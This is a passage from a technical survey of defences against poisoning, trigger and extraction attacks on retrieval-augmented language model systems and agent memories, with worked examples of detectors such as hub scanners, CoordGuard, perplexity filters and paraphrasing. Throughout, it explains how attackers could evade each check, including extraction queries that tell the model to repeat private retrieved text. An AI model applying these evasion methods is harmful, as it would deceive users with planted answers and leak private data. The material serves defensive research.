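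A defender can do better with a short list of suspect documents, such as recent uploads from unknown accounts. If the filter rejects any query whose similarity to a listed document is above 0.60, every accepted query has a similarity of at most 0.60 to all of them. This is the same guarantee as for stored entries, and it still doesn't control rank. A suspect document with a similarity of 0.50 can rank first if the query has moved away from all the other documents.

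To control rank, the defender can measure the margin, which is the target's similarity minus the k-th highest similarity among the other documents. Apart from ties, the margin is positive exactly when the target is in the top k. But a filter that rejects every query with a positive margin blocks any query that would retrieve a suspect document. Removing those documents from the results would protect users just as well and still let the system answer the query.

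### A continuity result for prompt filters

Continuity also limits defences that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied programs that change prompts before a language model receives them. A continuous score f measures how far the model's response departs from safe behaviour, and a prompt is safe if f is below a threshold τ. They proved that a rewriter can't have all three of these properties when some prompts are safe and others are not:

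- Similar prompts get similar rewrites, so the rewriter is continuous.
- Safe prompts stay unchanged.
- Every rewritten prompt is safe.

The result requires a connected space of prompts, meaning one that doesn't split into separate pieces. In a simple case, prompts are numbered from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The rewriter must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 isn't below the threshold. A discontinuous rewriter can leave everything below 0.5 alone and send everything else to 0, which makes every result safe.

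The general proof uses the same argument, and Bhatt and colleagues checked it with the proof checker Lean. A version of the result still holds if the rewriter rewords safe prompts without changing their scores. They also prove that a larger region stays unsafe when the score rises steeply enough relative to how fast the rewriter can lower it.

The theorem can apply to dense retrieval if f is the target document's margin and τ is zero. The margin changes continuously as the query's vector moves. A continuous rewriter that leaves every safe query vector unchanged must therefore also leave unchanged some vector for which the target ties for last place in the results. A tie may do little harm, and the basic theorem doesn't show that the target ever ranks higher.

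In Gowda's setting, MEMSAD accepts or rejects an entry, whereas the rewriter here must turn every prompt into another prompt. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude classifiers that reject inputs, hard blocklists, output filters and combinations of defences. Their result therefore doesn't show that a query filter must fail, and it doesn't support Gowda's claim that only monotone detectors resist evasion.

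The experiments also show how much the restriction to continuous rewriters matters. Bhatt and colleagues mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses by how indirectly a prompt asked for unsafe content and how strongly it claimed authority. They then simulated defences that moved prompts around this map. Without a defence, 66 of the 82 tested positions were unsafe. One smooth defence left 68 unsafe, including all three that the theorem predicted, but they had designed it to move prompts almost sideways, with little movement towards safety. A discontinuous defence that could move a prompt up to eight grid steps left none unsafe.

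Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets of inputs, which suits text because it doesn't require continuity. If a rewriter leaves safe inputs unchanged and makes every unsafe input safe, it must give at least two different inputs the same result. For search queries, this can be what the defender wants. For instance, removing invisible characters from a RAG-Pull query leaves the same text as the honest query.

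## Checks on the geometry of embeddings

Geometric checks use properties of embeddings other than query-document similarity, such as a vector's length, its distance from other vectors or how tightly a group of vectors clusters. They may catch items that a similarity threshold misses, but they lack the monotone detector's guarantee, because an attacker may be able to lower the check's score without lowering the item's rank. Most of the checks below examine stored or retrieved passages. Only GeoDetect, a detector for image-and-text models, examines the altered input itself.

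### Vector length

A length filter rejects a stored passage if its embedding v is longer than every benign embedding b:

‖v‖ > max ‖b‖

Checking the length of passage vectors is useful when a system ranks by raw inner product, because extra length raises a passage's score for every query that has a positive cosine with it. Early optimised passages had unusually long vectors for this reason, and Zhong and colleagues noted that a defender could find these passages by their vector length.

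Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the filter against GASLITE, their own attack, which appends an optimised string to a message the attacker wants to spread. They planted ten passages for queries about a single concept, such as Harry Potter, in a system using a version of Contriever. The filter worked against the standard attack. They then added a penalty for long vectors to the attack's objective, and at least one planted passage still reached the top ten for 9.6% of the queries after filtering. For older attacks, the figure was about zero. Shortening the vectors to evade the filter made the attack less successful.

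Even a perfectly enforced limit on vector length leaves the attacker some advantage. Suppose the longest benign vector has length 2.0, and the last genuine passage in the results has length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.60 with the query. Leaving out the query's length, that passage has a dot-product score of 0.90. A planted passage of length 2.0 needs a cosine of only 0.45 to match it. Cosine ranking ignores length, so attackers gain nothing by increasing it, and length checks are of little use for detecting them.

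An attacker who can corrupt the retriever's training data doesn't need long vectors. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) put grammatical mistakes into both the question and the matching passage in 20% of the training pairs, and the retriever learned to match text with mistakes to other such text. The researchers then planted 10,000 passages with mistakes in a collection of 21 million. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, a planted passage reached the top five for 52.2% of questions with mistakes and only 1.5% of correct ones.

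The embeddings of planted and clean passages overlapped in length, which makes sense because nobody had optimised the planted passages' embeddings. But the evidence is a plot, with no detection rate. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the lengths came from the retriever or from GPT-2, a general language model, and only the retriever's lengths would test the filter properly.

Filters for unnatural text have a similar weakness. Ben-Tov and Sharif set a limit on perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text a low probability. The filter caught standard GASLITE passages in a system using the E5 retriever. But the attack kept most of its success when they penalised perplexity during optimisation, shortened the optimised string to ten tokens, or chose tokens only from the 1% that GPT-2 rated most likely. Long and colleagues also found that their passages were hard to tell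 from clean ones by likelihood, although optimised passages from Zhong and colleagues' attack stood out clearly.

### Distance from other documents

An outlier detector flags documents that lie far from the rest. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, gives a simple version, where e is a document's embedding and c is the average of all stored embeddings:

distance from the centre = 1 − cos(e, c)

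This check scores how far a document's direction is from the collection's average, because a document optimised for particular queries may differ from the collection as a whole. Hubs score low because they sit near the centre. In the earlier example with four documents, the hub H is the most dangerous document but looks the most ordinary. It points in exactly the direction of the average and scores 0, while documents A to D score between 0.15 and 0.31.

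An attacker who targets a single query can also reduce this score. Suppose the query's cosine with the centre is 0.50, and the attacker wants a planted document with a similarity of 0.78 to the query. By Schubert's formula, the document's cosine with the centre can be anything from −0.15 to 0.93, so its outlier score can range from 1.15 down to 0.07 with no change in retrieval similarity. An attacker writing real text has less freedom, but doesn't have to give up any similarity to get a lower score.

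The difficulty of detecting planted documents also depends on the collection. In an exploratory test with nine attacks per collection, Thornton reported that it differed by a factor of 13 to 62 between questions about computer security and Wikipedia articles. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are common in the security collection but rare in general text, so a detector that works on one collection may fail on the other.

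The Mahalanobis distance is a more refined outlier score, which allows for benign embeddings varying more in some directions than others:

√((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ))

Here μ is the mean benign embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how those variations relate. Suppose benign embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.10 in one direction and 0.02 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. A shift of 0.06 is then 0.6 standard deviations in the first direction and 3 in the second.

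A nearest-neighbour score measures how far an entry is from the benign entries closest to it. A high score means the entry is isolated.

Gowda compared these two scores with MEMSAD and with an energy score, which combines an entry's similarities to past queries. The test used a memory of 1,000 entries, and for AgentPoison, the calibration queries contained the trigger. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by the true-positive rate at the method's own threshold:

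| Score | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMSAD | 1.000 (100%) | 0.914 (80%) | 0.816 (40%) |
| Energy | 0.945 (40%) | 0.969 (20%) | 0.698 (40%) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.420 (100%) | 0.694 (100%) | 0.452 (100%) |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.533 (0%) | 0.786 (40%) | 0.534 (0%) |

The Mahalanobis detector caught every attack only because it flagged nearly everything, including 96.4% of benign entries. Its AUROC was below 0.5 for two attacks, so planted entries tended to look more ordinary than benign ones. Gowda attributes this to genuine memories being so varied that many of them look like outliers.

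Too little calibration data may also have contributed. Gowda's main experiments used 50 benign samples and 384-dimensional embeddings. Fifty vectors can vary in at most 49 independent directions around their mean, so they provide no estimate of the variance in the other 335. If the Mahalanobis detector used the same 50 samples, a new benign entry could look extremely distant just by differing in one of those 335 directions. The method might do better with several thousand samples.

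MEMSAD and the energy score compare an entry with past queries, whereas the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores compare it only with benign entries. The gap in AUROC suggests that these planted entries stand out by how well they match queries, and hardly at all by their position among other entries. An attacker could probably make them even less isolated by copying the subject and style of genuine memories. This needn't make them less similar to the victim's query, because genuine memories on the same subject also match it.

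Gowda's converse theorem applies to the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores because neither is monotone. A more practical objection is that both scores had low AUROCs even against these attackers, who weren't trying to evade them.

### The energy score as a smoothed maximum

The energy score did much better, and its formula helps to explain why. For an entry e and m past queries q₁ to qₘ, it is:

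E = T log Σ exp(cos(e, qᵢ)/T)

The original formula has a minus sign in front, so it gives low values to close matches. Gowda reversed the sign so that high scores would be suspicious. T is a positive number called the temperature.

Let M be the entry's highest cosine with any past query. The sum includes exp(M/T), and none of its m terms is larger than that, so the sum lies between exp(M/T) and m exp(M/T). Taking logarithms and multiplying by T gives:

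M ≤ E ≤ M + T log m

At a low temperature, E is therefore almost equal to the maximum similarity, and at a higher temperature it is close to the mean, apart from a constant. In the MEMSAD example, one entry had cosines of 0.72, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.25. With T = 0.1, its energy score is 0.725, close to the maximum of 0.72. With T = 1, its score is 1.805. Subtracting log 4, which is the same for every entry, leaves 0.419, close to the mean of 0.40.

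The temperature also determines whether the score is close to monotone. In an earlier example, an attacker moved an entry closer to the victim's query and further from the only other past query, which lowered MEMSAD's score. The energy score responds differently at the two temperatures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the victim's query | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Similarity to the other query | 0.48 | 0.24 |
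| MEMSAD's deployed score | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Energy score, T = 0.1 | 0.626 | 0.642 |
| Energy score, T = 1 | 1.235 | 1.153 |

As the attack improves, the score rises at T = 0.1 but falls at T = 1, so at T = 1 the attacker can evade it the same way they can evade MEMSAD.

Because E is never less than M, a threshold on E also limits the maximum similarity. This limit is useful only at low temperatures. With 20 past queries and a mean similarity of 0.35, benign entries score about 3.35 at T = 1, so the threshold would have to be above 3. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so this threshold would not limit it. At T = 0.01, the score is at most 0.03 above the maximum similarity.

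Even then, an energy filter mostly duplicates the maximum-similarity filter and leaves the same band unflagged. It also needs careful calibration. In Gowda's results, it had the best AUROC for MINJA, at 0.969, but caught only 20% of MINJA's entries at its threshold. A different threshold could catch more, but the comparison gives no false-positive rate for it.

### How often a passage appears in results

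A hub detector runs many sample queries and flags documents that appear in the results too often. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* describes an open-source scanner from Cisco that samples 10,000 queries. Half are the embeddings of random documents and half are the centres of document clusters. The scanner retrieves the top 20 documents for each query and counts how often each document appears, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches.

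The scanner then measures how far each document's rate h is from the typical rate:

z = (h − median)/MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the rates from their median. An extreme hub has little effect on it. Suppose five documents appear for 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 40% of queries. The median is 3% and the MAD is 1%, so the hub's score is 37. The hub inflates the ordinary mean and standard deviation, so a score based on them would be only 2.0.

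A second measure, cluster spread, checks whether a document's appearances come from many subjects. The scanner sorts the queries into n clusters and finds the share p of the document's appearances that comes from each one:

spread = −Σ p log p / log n

The spread is 0 if all the appearances come from one cluster and 1 if they come equally from every cluster. Hubs optimised for varied queries had a spread of 0.92, compared with 0.06 for hubs aimed at one subject.

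In collections of about 5,000 images with ten planted hubs, nine of the hubs were among the scanner's ten highest-scoring items, and all ten were among the top 20. The scanner also tests whether a document still appears in search results when random noise alters the queries. This test is harder to interpret, because the paper credits it with catching hubs made by averaging documents, which lost up to 68% of their appearances. The scanner raises the scores of stable items, which would help those hubs avoid detection.

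The largest test scanned one million web passages from MS MARCO. The 99th percentile of the scores was 2.3, the 99.9th was 5.0, and every flagged passage scored below 10. The paper compares these figures with scores of 13 to 17 for planted hubs, but those hubs came from the tests on collections of about 5,000 items. The million passages contained no planted hubs, so the test is evidence about false alarms at this scale and doesn't measure detection.

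The two sets of scores may not be on the same scale. With the stated settings, 10,000 queries return 200,000 results, so at least 800,000 of the million passages never appear. The median and the MAD are then both zero, so the scanner must use some substitute for the MAD to avoid dividing by zero. In a collection of 5,000 items, each appears 40 times on average. A hub that captured 20% of all queries would probably stand out in either collection, but a cut-off of 10 needs testing with hubs planted in the larger one.

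An attacker can lower a planted item's score by targeting a narrower range of queries, without making the item less similar to those queries. Suppose a collection has 5,000 items and 100 equally common subjects. The average item appears in the top 20 for 0.4% of queries. A planted item that appears there for every query on one subject does so for 1% of all queries, only 2.5 times the average. In a test with ten such hubs and 15 harmless hubs of broad appeal, the scanner's top-ranked items included none of the planted hubs, because the broad hubs had filled the list for review. The AUROC for the planted hubs was still 0.995, because they outscored nearly all ordinary items.

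When the testers ran only queries from the targeted subject, the scanner found all ten. A defender who doesn't know the target would have to scan every subject separately and review the top items for each. This still wouldn't find a passage that appears for only one query. It would probably also miss passages that need a trigger, because neither random documents nor cluster centres would normally contain one.

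Thornton proposes a different measure for narrowly targeted attacks. It compares a document's retrieval rate for sensitive queries, such as those about bypassing a login, with its rate for harmless ones:

sensitive rate / (sensitive rate + harmless rate)

A document that appears for 80% of sensitive queries and 1% of harmless ones scores 0.99. A genuine guide to account recovery might score as high, so the measure can flag documents for review but can't show that they are malicious. It also fails for broad attacks. In 25 attacks on a sample of Wikipedia articles, Thornton's planted documents appeared for every target query and for an average of 92% to 100% of harmless ones. They would score only 0.50 to 0.52, although a hub detector should find them easily.

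### Density among the returned passages

Attackers often plant several passages that support the same false answer. If these passages are retrieved together, they tend to be similar to one another as well as to the query. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) describe CoordGuard, which looks for such a group among the retrieved passages before a language model reads them. It needs neither examples of attacks nor access to the rest of the collection.

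CoordGuard can use a different encoder from the retriever's. Let sᵢ be passage i's similarity to the query and Sᵢⱼ the similarity between passages i and j. The check has four steps:

1. It calculates a weighted similarity for each pair, Wᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ × min(sᵢ, sⱼ). Two passages get a high value only if both match the query.
2. It subtracts the median of these values and divides by their MAD.
3. It links every pair whose result is above 1. Passages connected by links form a group.
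4. It scores each group C by multiplying the average similarity within the group, the group's average similarity to the query, and log(1 + |C|), where |C| is the number of passages.

Suppose a system returns five passages whose similarities to the query are 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.72 and 0.60, and the attacker planted the first three.

| Pair | Similarity to each other | Lower query similarity | Weighted similarity | After step 2 |
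|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.702 | 2.62 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.669 | 2.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.654 | 2.19 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.432 | 0.22 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.418 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.396 | −0.10 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.300 | −0.95 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.300 | −0.95 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.288 | −1.05 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.270 | −1.21 |

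The median is 0.407 and the MAD is 0.113. Only the pairs among passages 1, 2 and 3 exceed 1, so they form the only group. Their average similarity is 0.88 to one another and 0.78 to the query. The group's score is 0.88 × 0.78 × log 4 = 0.95.

CoordGuard has two modes. The always-filter mode removes the highest-scoring group whenever it finds one, which here leaves passages 4 and 5. The gated mode removes the group only if its score exceeds a threshold the defender set using benign queries.

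The always-filter mode also acts on most benign queries. Half of the ten pairs are normally more than one MAD from the median, by the definition of the MAD. At least one pair gets a link unless all of those pairs are below the median. In the tests, CoordGuard removed passages for 92% of attacked queries and 90% of benign ones, with about half of the five passages removed on average.

Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard on questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. For each question, a language model wrote three passages that supported the same wrong answer in different words. The retriever then picked five passages from a pool of these three and 50 genuine ones. It picked at least one planted passage for 94.1% of questions and all three for 52.9%.

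The table shows the share of questions answered correctly without an attack, and how often the system gave the attacker's answer when at least one planted passage was retrieved. The percentile is the point in the benign scores where the defender set the gate:

| Setting | Correct without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Gate at the 95th percentile, Contriever | 33.0% | 44.4% |
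| Gate at the 90th percentile, Contriever | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Gate at the 80th percentile, Contriever | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Always filter, Contriever | 25.4% | 21.1% |
| Always filter, E5 | 19.2% | 16.7% |

The strongest setting, always filtering with E5, reduces attack success by 71% but loses most of the benefit of retrieval. Without retrieved passages, the language model answered 15.5% of the questions correctly. Retrieval raised this by 17.3 percentage points, and the strongest setting keeps only 3.7 of those points. The gate at the 80th percentile is a much better compromise for most systems, although a third of the attacks still succeed.

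Of the questions where CoordGuard reduced accuracy, 80% had their evidence in a single tight group of passages. On HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several sources, always filtering lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points and reduced attack success from 73.5% to 30.9%.

The gate can't do much better because the groups in attacked and benign results have similar scores. Across seven encoders, the AUROC was between 0.657 and 0.740. Genuine passages about the same person or event are also similar to one another and to the query.

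The choice of passages to remove did matter. When Li and colleagues removed the same number of passages at random, 47% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 13% to 18% when they used one of several methods to choose a group. Removing the largest group worked about as well as using the full score. Conventional outlier detection did badly. A filter for isolated passages removed every planted passage in only 17% of attacks, while CoordGuard did so in 73%.

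In principle, an attacker could lower the group's score without losing any retrieval similarity. Three passages that each have a similarity of 0.78 to the query can lie on different sides of it. If they are evenly spaced around it, their average similarity to one another is 0.78² − (1 − 0.78²)/2, or 0.41, and the group's score would fall from 0.95 to 0.45. That score might pass the gate, but a defense that always filters could still remove the passages, because links depend on how close a pair is relative to the other pairs.

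The embeddings of real passages that support one answer seem to have much less room to spread out. An attacker who chose among candidate texts to lower the score reduced it only from 0.86 to 0.81. This raised attack success against a defence that always filters from 18.0% to 21.9%. It weakened a gate at the 95th percentile more, reducing the share of attacked queries it acted on from 33% to 13%. In another test, making the passages give conflicting reasons for the same wrong answer raised their group score from 0.950 to 1.010, probably because every passage still mentioned the subject of the question. None of these attackers optimised directly against the whole system, so the results don't give an upper limit on evasion.

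Planting fewer passages is an easier way to evade CoordGuard. Li and colleagues kept the questions and genuine evidence the same and changed only the number of planted passages in the results:

| Planted passages retrieved | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, always filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 8.1% |

The second and third passages add slightly to the attacker's success against an undefended system but reduce it by more than half against CoordGuard. An attacker who knows about the defence would therefore do better to get just one passage retrieved. Li and colleagues say this weakness arises because a lone passage can't form a group. But the filter still cut the success of single-passage attacks from 48.4% to 21.3%, so it must often have removed the passage, presumably because the passage was close enough to a genuine one to form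 a group with it.

A defender can recover some accuracy by filling the places left empty by filtering with lower-ranked passages. In cases where the undefended system had given the attacker's answer, this raised the share of correct answers from 21.0% with filtering alone to 40.2%. The test favoured this defence because the attacker's passages competed only for the top places, so the replacements were always clean. If the searched collection contains the attacker's passages, the replacements can include more of them.

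### Altered images far from ordinary ones

An attacker who alters an image may push its embedding off the manifold, the part of the space where ordinary inputs usually lie. *GeoDetect* (2026) applies this idea to vision-language models, which embed images and text in a shared space. It finds that attacked inputs are, on average, further from randomly chosen points than clean inputs are. The paper reports reliable detection across several model designs, for attacks on one or both types of input, including when attackers adapt to the detector.

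The average distance to random points has a close connection with distance from the centre. For an input e and many reference points, all of length 1:

average squared distance = 2 − 2(e · c)

Here c is the average of the reference points. A detector that used this score would therefore rank inputs by their distance from c. With the four documents from earlier as reference points, the hub H scores 0.47 and the documents score 0.70 to 0.94. An attack that moves an image towards c would lower its score, even if the image then matched the attacker's document better.

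Whether this happens in practice depends on where the attacker's target lies. Medusa moves the embedding of a healthy X-ray towards those of reports of disease. GeoDetect could detect the altered embedding before retrieval if it lies between the usual regions for images and text, but its distance from random points may look normal if it lies among genuine X-rays of diseased lungs. A hospital would need to measure GeoDetect's score on its own X-rays, including diseased ones, because a threshold set only on healthy images could flag genuine X-rays from the patients who most need an accurate result.

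## Checks on the query before retrieval

An attack such as GGPP, which changes only the query, calls for defences that inspect or rewrite the query before the search runs.

### Perplexity

Perplexity filters, which flag text that a language model rates as improbable, can screen queries as well as stored passages. If pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it, the perplexity of n tokens is:

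exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

When every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. In the examples below, ordinary tokens have that probability. A misspelled word counts as one token with a probability of one in a million, and each of the attacker's tokens has a probability of one in 10,000.

| Query | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Honest, ten tokens, no mistakes | 20 |
| Honest, thirty tokens, one misspelling | 29 |
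| Ten-token question with five attack tokens in front | 159 |
| Honest, five tokens, one misspelling | 174 |

A threshold that catches the attack also flags the short misspelled query. The longer query contains the same mistake, but its 29 ordinary tokens reduce the effect on its score. Many real searches, such as those in MS MARCO, are closer in length to the short query. Informal queries such as "cheap flights nyc" also leave out the small words that make a sentence predictable. A defender could set a separate threshold for each query length, but the threshold for short queries would have to be high, which would let more attacks through.

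An attack can look ordinary. One of the GGPP prefixes that Hu and colleagues published is little more than the name of a different Nobel laureate, though another is gibberish.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether perplexity could detect texts with added emoticons, and found that any threshold that caught most altered texts also flagged many clean ones. They compared texts with and without emoticons, but didn't test short or informal queries separately. It is unclear how they computed the scores, because the model they name, cl100k_base, is a tokenizer. It splits text into tokens but doesn't assign the probabilities needed to compute perplexity.

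### Probes on the encoder's activations

The encoder's internal activity may show a change that isn't visible in the text. When Hu and colleagues added a GGPP prefix to a question about a Nobel laureate, the activity in GPT-J-6B linked to the laureate's name weakened. They built two detectors based on this observation.

SATe uses every attention weight in the encoder. These weights set how much each token draws on every other token, so their number grows with the square of the query's length. The ACT probe uses only the last layer's activations and classifies them with logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs. ACT uses each token's vector before any averaging, so it can detect a few odd tokens at the start of the query.

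| | SATe | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per query | 4.9 to 12.4 million | 430,000 to 451,000 |
| AUROC, three general language models | 0.913 to 0.999 | 0.864 to 0.996 |
| AUROC, SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.999 to 1.000 |
| Response time | 19 to 71 ms | 0.9 to 3.2 ms |
| Training time | 81 to 214 seconds | 4 to 6 seconds |

ACT is the more practical of the two because it is over 20 times faster and just as accurate with SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the only retrieval model tested.

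The error rates vary more than one would expect from the AUROC. For GPT-J-6B on questions about basketball players, ACT caught 80% of the attacks and flagged about 18% of the harmless queries, a rate inferred from its precision. With SFR-Embedding-Mistral, it caught 98% to 99% of the attacks and flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless queries.

These figures come from a narrow test. For each dataset, Hu and colleagues used 100 queries with GGPP prefixes and 100 with harmless prefixes of the same length, made of words from the correct passage. They trained on 60% of these and tested on the rest, averaging over ten runs. ACT therefore had 120 training examples for at least 430,000 inputs. The questions in each dataset followed a template and every query had a prefix, so the probe may have learned to tell a relevant prefix from an irrelevant one in a familiar kind of question. The test doesn't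 measure how often the probe would flag an ordinary query with no prefix, or one with a typo.

The attacker also did not try to evade the probes. GGPP requires full access to the encoder, so an attacker who also obtained the probe could look for a prefix that moves the query's embedding while keeping the probe's score low. A defender who rents an encoder from another company may not be able to use a probe, because such services often return only the finished embedding.

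### A classifier for emoticons

Zhou and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to detect emoticons, one known kind of trigger. For the training data, they inserted up to eight emoticons, from a pool of about 1,500, at random positions in each of roughly 760,000 texts and left a similar number clean. The classifier was 99.22% accurate on a test set of about 7,000 texts.

Most of the training texts must have been passages, because Natural Questions has 2.7 million passages and only 6,289 queries. A defender who wants to screen queries should therefore test the classifier on short texts first. The classifier also recognises only emoticons. Zhou and colleagues didn't test it on other symbols, and they consider training a separate model for each type of symbol too resource-intensive.

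An accuracy of 99.22% still allows many false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.78% of clean texts, it will flag 780 of every 100,000 ordinary queries. It would flag about 21,000 clean passages if the defender ran it over the whole Natural Questions collection to find five planted ones.

An emoticon in a query isn't proof of an attack, because it helps an attacker only if the collection contains planted text with the same emoticon. Removing the emoticon is milder than refusing the query, and it may even help an honest user, because Zhou and colleagues found that emoticons made the retriever worse at ranking relevant documents on four standard search datasets.

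### Normalising symbols

Symbol normalisation converts a query to a standard form before the encoder processes it. The defender can delete invisible characters, which RAG-Pull depends on, and replace unusual versions of a letter with the usual one. This takes almost no time and doesn't require a language model.

Character filtering does less against emoticons, because they are made of ordinary punctuation marks, which are valid characters. A list of known emoticons would soon be out of date, since Zhou and colleagues note that there are tens of thousands of forms and that people keep inventing more. Deleting every run of punctuation would be a broader rule, but it would turn a search for "C++" into a search for "C". Even invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as keeping neighbouring letters from joining in Persian. A defender should therefore choose rules that suit the languages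 and subjects people search for.

### Paraphrasing

A defender can also have a language model rewrite the query and search with the new version. Zhou and colleagues generated five paraphrases of each query, retrieved passages and wrote an answer for each one, then combined the five answers. The success rate of the emoticon attack fell from about 100% to zero on both datasets they tested.

Five paraphrases may be more than this attack requires. The attack fails without the emoticon, so one paraphrase that drops it should be enough. The other four help if one paraphrase keeps the emoticon.

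Long and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite queries whose grammatical mistakes acted as triggers. The table shows how often at least one planted passage appeared in the results:

| Queries | Top 5 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without mistakes | 0.15% | 1.43% |
| With mistakes | 6.59% | 15.26% |
| With mistakes, then paraphrased | 0.10% | 1.33% |

Paraphrasing removed the trigger's effect completely. The 0.05-point gap between the first and last rows is about one query in 2,000. However, the attack was already weak here. It did far better on SQuAD, but Long and colleagues didn't report a paraphrasing test there.

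They warn that paraphrasing may change a query's meaning and make retrieval worse, but neither they nor Zhou and colleagues measured the loss on clean queries. The best available estimate comes from Li and colleagues' robustness tests, described earlier, in which paraphrasing reduced retrieval performance by up to 20% on short queries and far less on long ones. A system that paraphrases every query could therefore lose more on ordinary searches than it gains by stopping a rare attack. Paraphrasing only the queries flagged by a check that needs less compute would avoid most of the loss.

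Paraphrasing did little to prevent extraction. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that copies a private collection through natural-sounding questions on topics the attack has not yet covered. Each query also includes an instruction for the language model to repeat the retrieved text. Without a defence, 250 queries extracted 574 different chunks of text from a collection of medical conversations.

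Lyu and colleagues then made five paraphrases of each query and retrieved three chunks for each, but leakage stayed high. This attack has no trigger for paraphrasing to remove, and a reworded question about strokes still retrieves conversations about strokes. A faithful paraphrase may also keep the instruction to repeat the text. Paraphrasing could even help the attacker, because five paraphrases can retrieve up to 15 chunks instead of three.

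The exact leakage counts warrant some caution. Lyu and colleagues report 1,099 leaked chunks, including repeats, even though 250 queries that return three chunks each can retrieve at most 750. They may have counted pieces smaller than a whole chunk.

### Adding noise

Random noise can disrupt an attack that depends on an exact position in the embedding space. If the defender adds noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of a query embedding, the gap between two documents' scores changes by a random amount. The standard deviation of that change is σ times the distance between the two documents' embeddings.

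Adding noise to the query embedding is most likely to reorder documents whose scores are close. In the earlier example with four documents, B's score is 0.096 higher than C's, and their embeddings are 1.131 apart. Noise with σ = 0.1 reverses their order in about 20% of searches. If a planted passage instead led the next document by 0.30 and their embeddings were 1 apart, the same noise would reverse their order in only about 0.1% of searches. Noise may therefore stop an attack that has only just succeeded, but noise too weak to affect a strong trigger already changes many legitimate results. Smoothing, which combines the results from many noisy copies of a query, can come with a proof of how much change it tolerates.

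Lyu and colleagues tested adding noise to the document embeddings, not the queries, with σ from 0.1 to 0.9. When the attacker was looking for personal details, the noise greatly reduced the number of details extracted but only slightly reduced the number of different chunks. When the attacker wanted any text at all, the number of chunks fell substantially. They say that large amounts of noise made the system less useful but don't say by how much.

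### Comparing results before and after rewriting

A defender can use paraphrasing to detect an attack as well as to remove it. An honest question should retrieve mostly the same documents after a rewording, while a triggered query loses its planted passages when the trigger disappears. The overlap between the two sets of results measures this:

overlap = number of documents in both top fives / 5

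To set a cut-off, the defender rewrites a sample of honest queries and counts the documents that stay. Suppose 200 queries give these counts:

| Documents in both top fives | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest queries | 60 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 7 | 3 |

If every query with an overlap below 0.4 is flagged, the check flags queries that keep one document or none. Ten of the 200 queries fall in this group, a false-positive rate of 5%. A cut-off of 0.6 would raise the rate to 15%.

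The table applies the 0.4 cut-off to four new queries. P stands for a planted passage and the other letters for genuine documents:

| Query | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Overlap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "renew passport" | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, F | 0.8 | Accept |
| Trigger with five planted passages | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 | G, H, I, J, K | 0 | Flag |
| "mercury temperature" | L, M, N, O, Q | L, R, S, T, U | 0.2 | Flag |
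| Trigger with one planted passage | P1, A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, E | 0.8 | Accept |

The third query is ambiguous but not manipulated. The original search returned two pages about the planet (L and M) and three about the metal. The language model rewrote the query as "What is the surface temperature of the planet Mercury?", which retrieved five pages about the planet, only one of them from the original list. For a query like this, the system could ask the user which meaning they intended.

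More seriously, the check misses the attack in the last query because the single planted passage, though ranked first, changes only one of the five results. The defender could also flag any query whose top result disappears after rewriting. This would catch the attack, but also flag legitimate queries whose best match depended on their exact wording.

The check needs a second search and a call to a language model for each query. It also misses extraction queries like ALDEN's, because rewording them doesn't change their results much.

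### Watching for near-repeats

Some attackers send a query, look at the result, change the query slightly and try again. Each attempt may look harmless, but the series contains many nearly identical queries.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this pattern in *AdvQDet* to protect image classifiers. Their system stores the embedding of every image submitted by any user and flags a new image if its cosine similarity with a stored one is above 0.90, or 0.95 for small images. They adapted CLIP's image encoder to give similar embeddings to different versions of the same picture, even when an attacker has altered the pixels.

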